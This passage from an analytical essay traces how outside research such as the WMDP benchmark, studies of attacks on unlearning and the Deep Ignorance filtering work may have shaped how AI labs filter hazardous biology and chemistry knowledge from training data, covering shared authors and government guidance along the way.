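xAI also uses WMDP. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) names WMDP as an example of a benchmark that the company reviews against outside standards, and its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has a section on WMDP under biological and chemical capabilities. The WMDP paper lists xAI among its affiliations, so the company had a link to the project from the start.

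Testing a model on WMDP is the third level of uptake, but it doesn't show that the company removed any hazardous knowledge. The test also has limited value for the strongest models, since GPT-4 already scored high on it in 2024.

Partly for that reason, developers have added harder tests, some from the same outside groups. One is the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to solve practical problems in virology laboratories. Four of its nine authors, including Nathaniel Li and Dan Hendrycks, had worked on WMDP. Wallace and colleagues replaced one of OpenAI's standard virology tests with SecureBio's version, which they describe as an update of the same evaluation. The test also appears in Amazon's chart and in xAI's model card. The outside groups have therefore continued to influence how labs measure biological risk, regardless of how the labs act on the results.

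### Citing the failures of unlearning

The best evidence that outside research affected a lab's reasoning is in the opening of Anthropic's post, where Chen and colleagues cite the attacks on unlearning as a reason to filter training data instead. In their review of earlier work, they add that unlearning may also damage useful abilities.

If this account is accurate, the outside work mostly steered Anthropic away from unlearning. Outsiders proposed the method, other researchers broke it, and Anthropic put its effort elsewhere. The published attacks may have spared the company long tests of unlearning, or confirmed something its researchers had already found. Papers usually present a neat line of reasoning worked out after the fact, and researchers who had chosen filtering for other reasons would have cited the same failures. The citation is good evidence that Anthropic's researchers knew the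 work and agreed with it, but weaker evidence that it changed their plans.

*Deep Ignorance* had a smaller effect on the post. Chen and colleagues cite it when they recommend tampering tests that they hadn't run, so the study may have influenced what they thought should come next.

OpenAI's researchers cite outside work in a similar way. At the end of their paper, Wallace and colleagues warn that even small open-weight models may eventually reach OpenAI's High level of risk. They say developers will probably need new methods to keep releasing models safely. Their first example is a way of stopping users from training a model towards certain tasks, for which they cite TAR, the tamper-resistant form of unlearning by Tamirisa and colleagues. OpenAI did not report using TAR on gpt-oss, and Qi and colleagues had already shown that it badly damaged a model, so the citation shows interest in the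 goal more than confidence in the method.

### People on both sides

Anjali Gopal is the only person listed as an author on both the WMDP paper, which has 57 authors, and Anthropic's post, which has 11. The WMDP paper lists her third, among its second co-authors. In 2024 she was at MIT and SecureBio, and had already studied how language models might help people obtain pathogens. By August 2025 she was working with Anthropic's researchers on filtering.

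Gopal could have brought experience of deciding which biology is hazardous enough to remove, a judgement that had taken much of the WMDP team's time. That is a guess, since she is sixth of the 11 authors and an author list doesn't show who decided what. The filter also clearly came from work inside Anthropic, as a version of the constitutional classifiers that the company had built to screen conversations. Mrinank Sharma, the first author of the paper on those classifiers, is the last author of the filtering post.

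Alexandr Wang, who led Scale AI when it worked on WMDP, moved to Meta in June 2025. In April 2026 Axios described Muse Spark as Meta's first AI model under him. But Meta had already mentioned filtering harmful data when it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Wang's move puts someone who knows the benchmark well in charge of a major developer's models, but it is not evidence that Meta removes weapons-relevant knowledge.

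Other connections predate WMDP. In 2023 Tomek Korbak and Ethan Perez were the first and last authors of *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, a study of how to shape a model's behaviour during pretraining instead of afterwards. Two years later Korbak, by then at the UK AI Security Institute, co-authored *Deep Ignorance*, and Perez co-authored Anthropic's post. Both publications cite the 2023 study. Jason Phang, another co-author of that study, had helped build GPT-NeoX-20B, an early EleutherAI model, and Wallace and colleagues thank him for feedback on the gpt-oss paper.

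These ties make it harder to describe influence as passing from outside groups to labs. The researchers belonged to one small field, had written papers together and read the same work, so similar projects could appear in the same month without either having prompted the other.

### What official guidance asks for

Governments first influenced this work by prompting outside research, rather than by asking labs to adopt outside ideas. Li and colleagues open their paper with the October 2023 White House executive order on AI, which called for research into whether models could help people develop chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber weapons. The order helped to motivate their WMDP benchmark, which companies then took up. By the time President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, researchers were using WMDP widely.

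Some of that connection remains in xAI's framework. The company cites an international standard for managing AI, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, and the practices of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It says it reviews these every year and works them into its benchmarks and safeguards. Its example, "aligning WMDP with biosecurity consensus", is too vague to show what changed.

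The European Union comes closer to asking for filtering. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, lists filtering and cleaning training data as an example of a safety measure. That entry refers to data that might give a model undesirable tendencies and doesn't mention weapons knowledge. The list also includes input and output filters and training models to refuse, but has no separate entry for unlearning. Because these are examples, a company can sign the code and choose other measures.

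Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the code. But the final text came out less than four weeks before gpt-oss and less than six weeks before Anthropic's post, so it is unlikely to have prompted either project. Earlier drafts had circulated since November 2024 and could have influenced Anthropic's work, but they came too late for GPT-4o. The code is more likely to affect whether companies keep filtering and what they document about it.

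Outside researchers also help write the official assessments. Stephen Casper, who co-led *Deep Ignorance*, and Mantas Mazeika, a WMDP co-author, both helped write the first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025. *Deep Ignorance* later opened with a passage from that report on the impossibility of recalling open weights once people have downloaded them. The report surveys evidence and sets no rules for developers. When such an assessment and an outside paper agree, they are not fully independent sources, and a company that follows one may be following the other.

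The framework that Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI is a more direct link, because Z.AI, a developer, endorsed the framework's advice about intervening in the training data.

### Would the labs have filtered anyway?

OpenAI and Anthropic both had their own reasons to filter. OpenAI screened GPT-4o's data for CBRN content, along with child sexual abuse material, hateful content and violence. It used its own safety classifiers and its Moderation API, a tool it already offered for detecting harmful content. OpenAI described the filtering as an extra layer and said that most effective safeguards come after pretraining. It seems to have been extending its ordinary content moderation to its training data.

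For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused the GPT-4o filters. If it had been responding to new outside research, it would probably have changed them, or at least compared them with something newer. It also halved several biology datasets, which doesn't resemble anything the outside groups had proposed.

Anthropic's researchers cited the company's Responsible Scaling Policy as a reason to limit the spread of CBRN information, and they built their filter from an in-house classifier. They didn't copy the distinctive parts of O'Brien and colleagues' method, such as using a blocklist to choose which documents to send to a classifier. When Jerry Wei later explained why Anthropic had set filtering aside, he relied on the company's own experiments. Those results seem to have influenced the decision more than the encouraging ones published by outside researchers.

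*Deep Ignorance* could have influenced Moonshot more easily than any other developer, because Moonshot's announcement came more than a year after the paper. But Moonshot's method shows little sign of influence. Moonshot dealt with a different subject at a later stage of training, and it explained the step by its own model's growing skill.

The labs would probably have tried filtering without the outside studies, and OpenAI very probably did. The case for outside influence is stronger for unlearning and strongest for testing. Without WMDP, Anthropic would have needed another measure of hazardous knowledge, and outsiders could not have made even a rough comparison between Anthropic's result and EleutherAI's.

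Internal records could settle much of this. If OpenAI's plans for its CBRN filter date from 2023 and mention only its own moderation work, WMDP did not influence it. If Anthropic had tested unlearning and rejected it before September 2024, the published attacks only confirmed its view. A plan that changed soon after those attacks appeared would be much better evidence of influence than a citation. Gopal and her co-authors could also say what prompted their project, although their memories may not be reliable.

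The contents of a company's filter could also show whether it borrowed from the outside work. O'Brien and colleagues built theirs from the WMDP forget papers, a collection that people must register to download. If a company trained a classifier on those papers or took terms from EleutherAI's blocklist, anyone with access to its code could verify that. The registration records for the forget papers might show which developers had requested them, and when.
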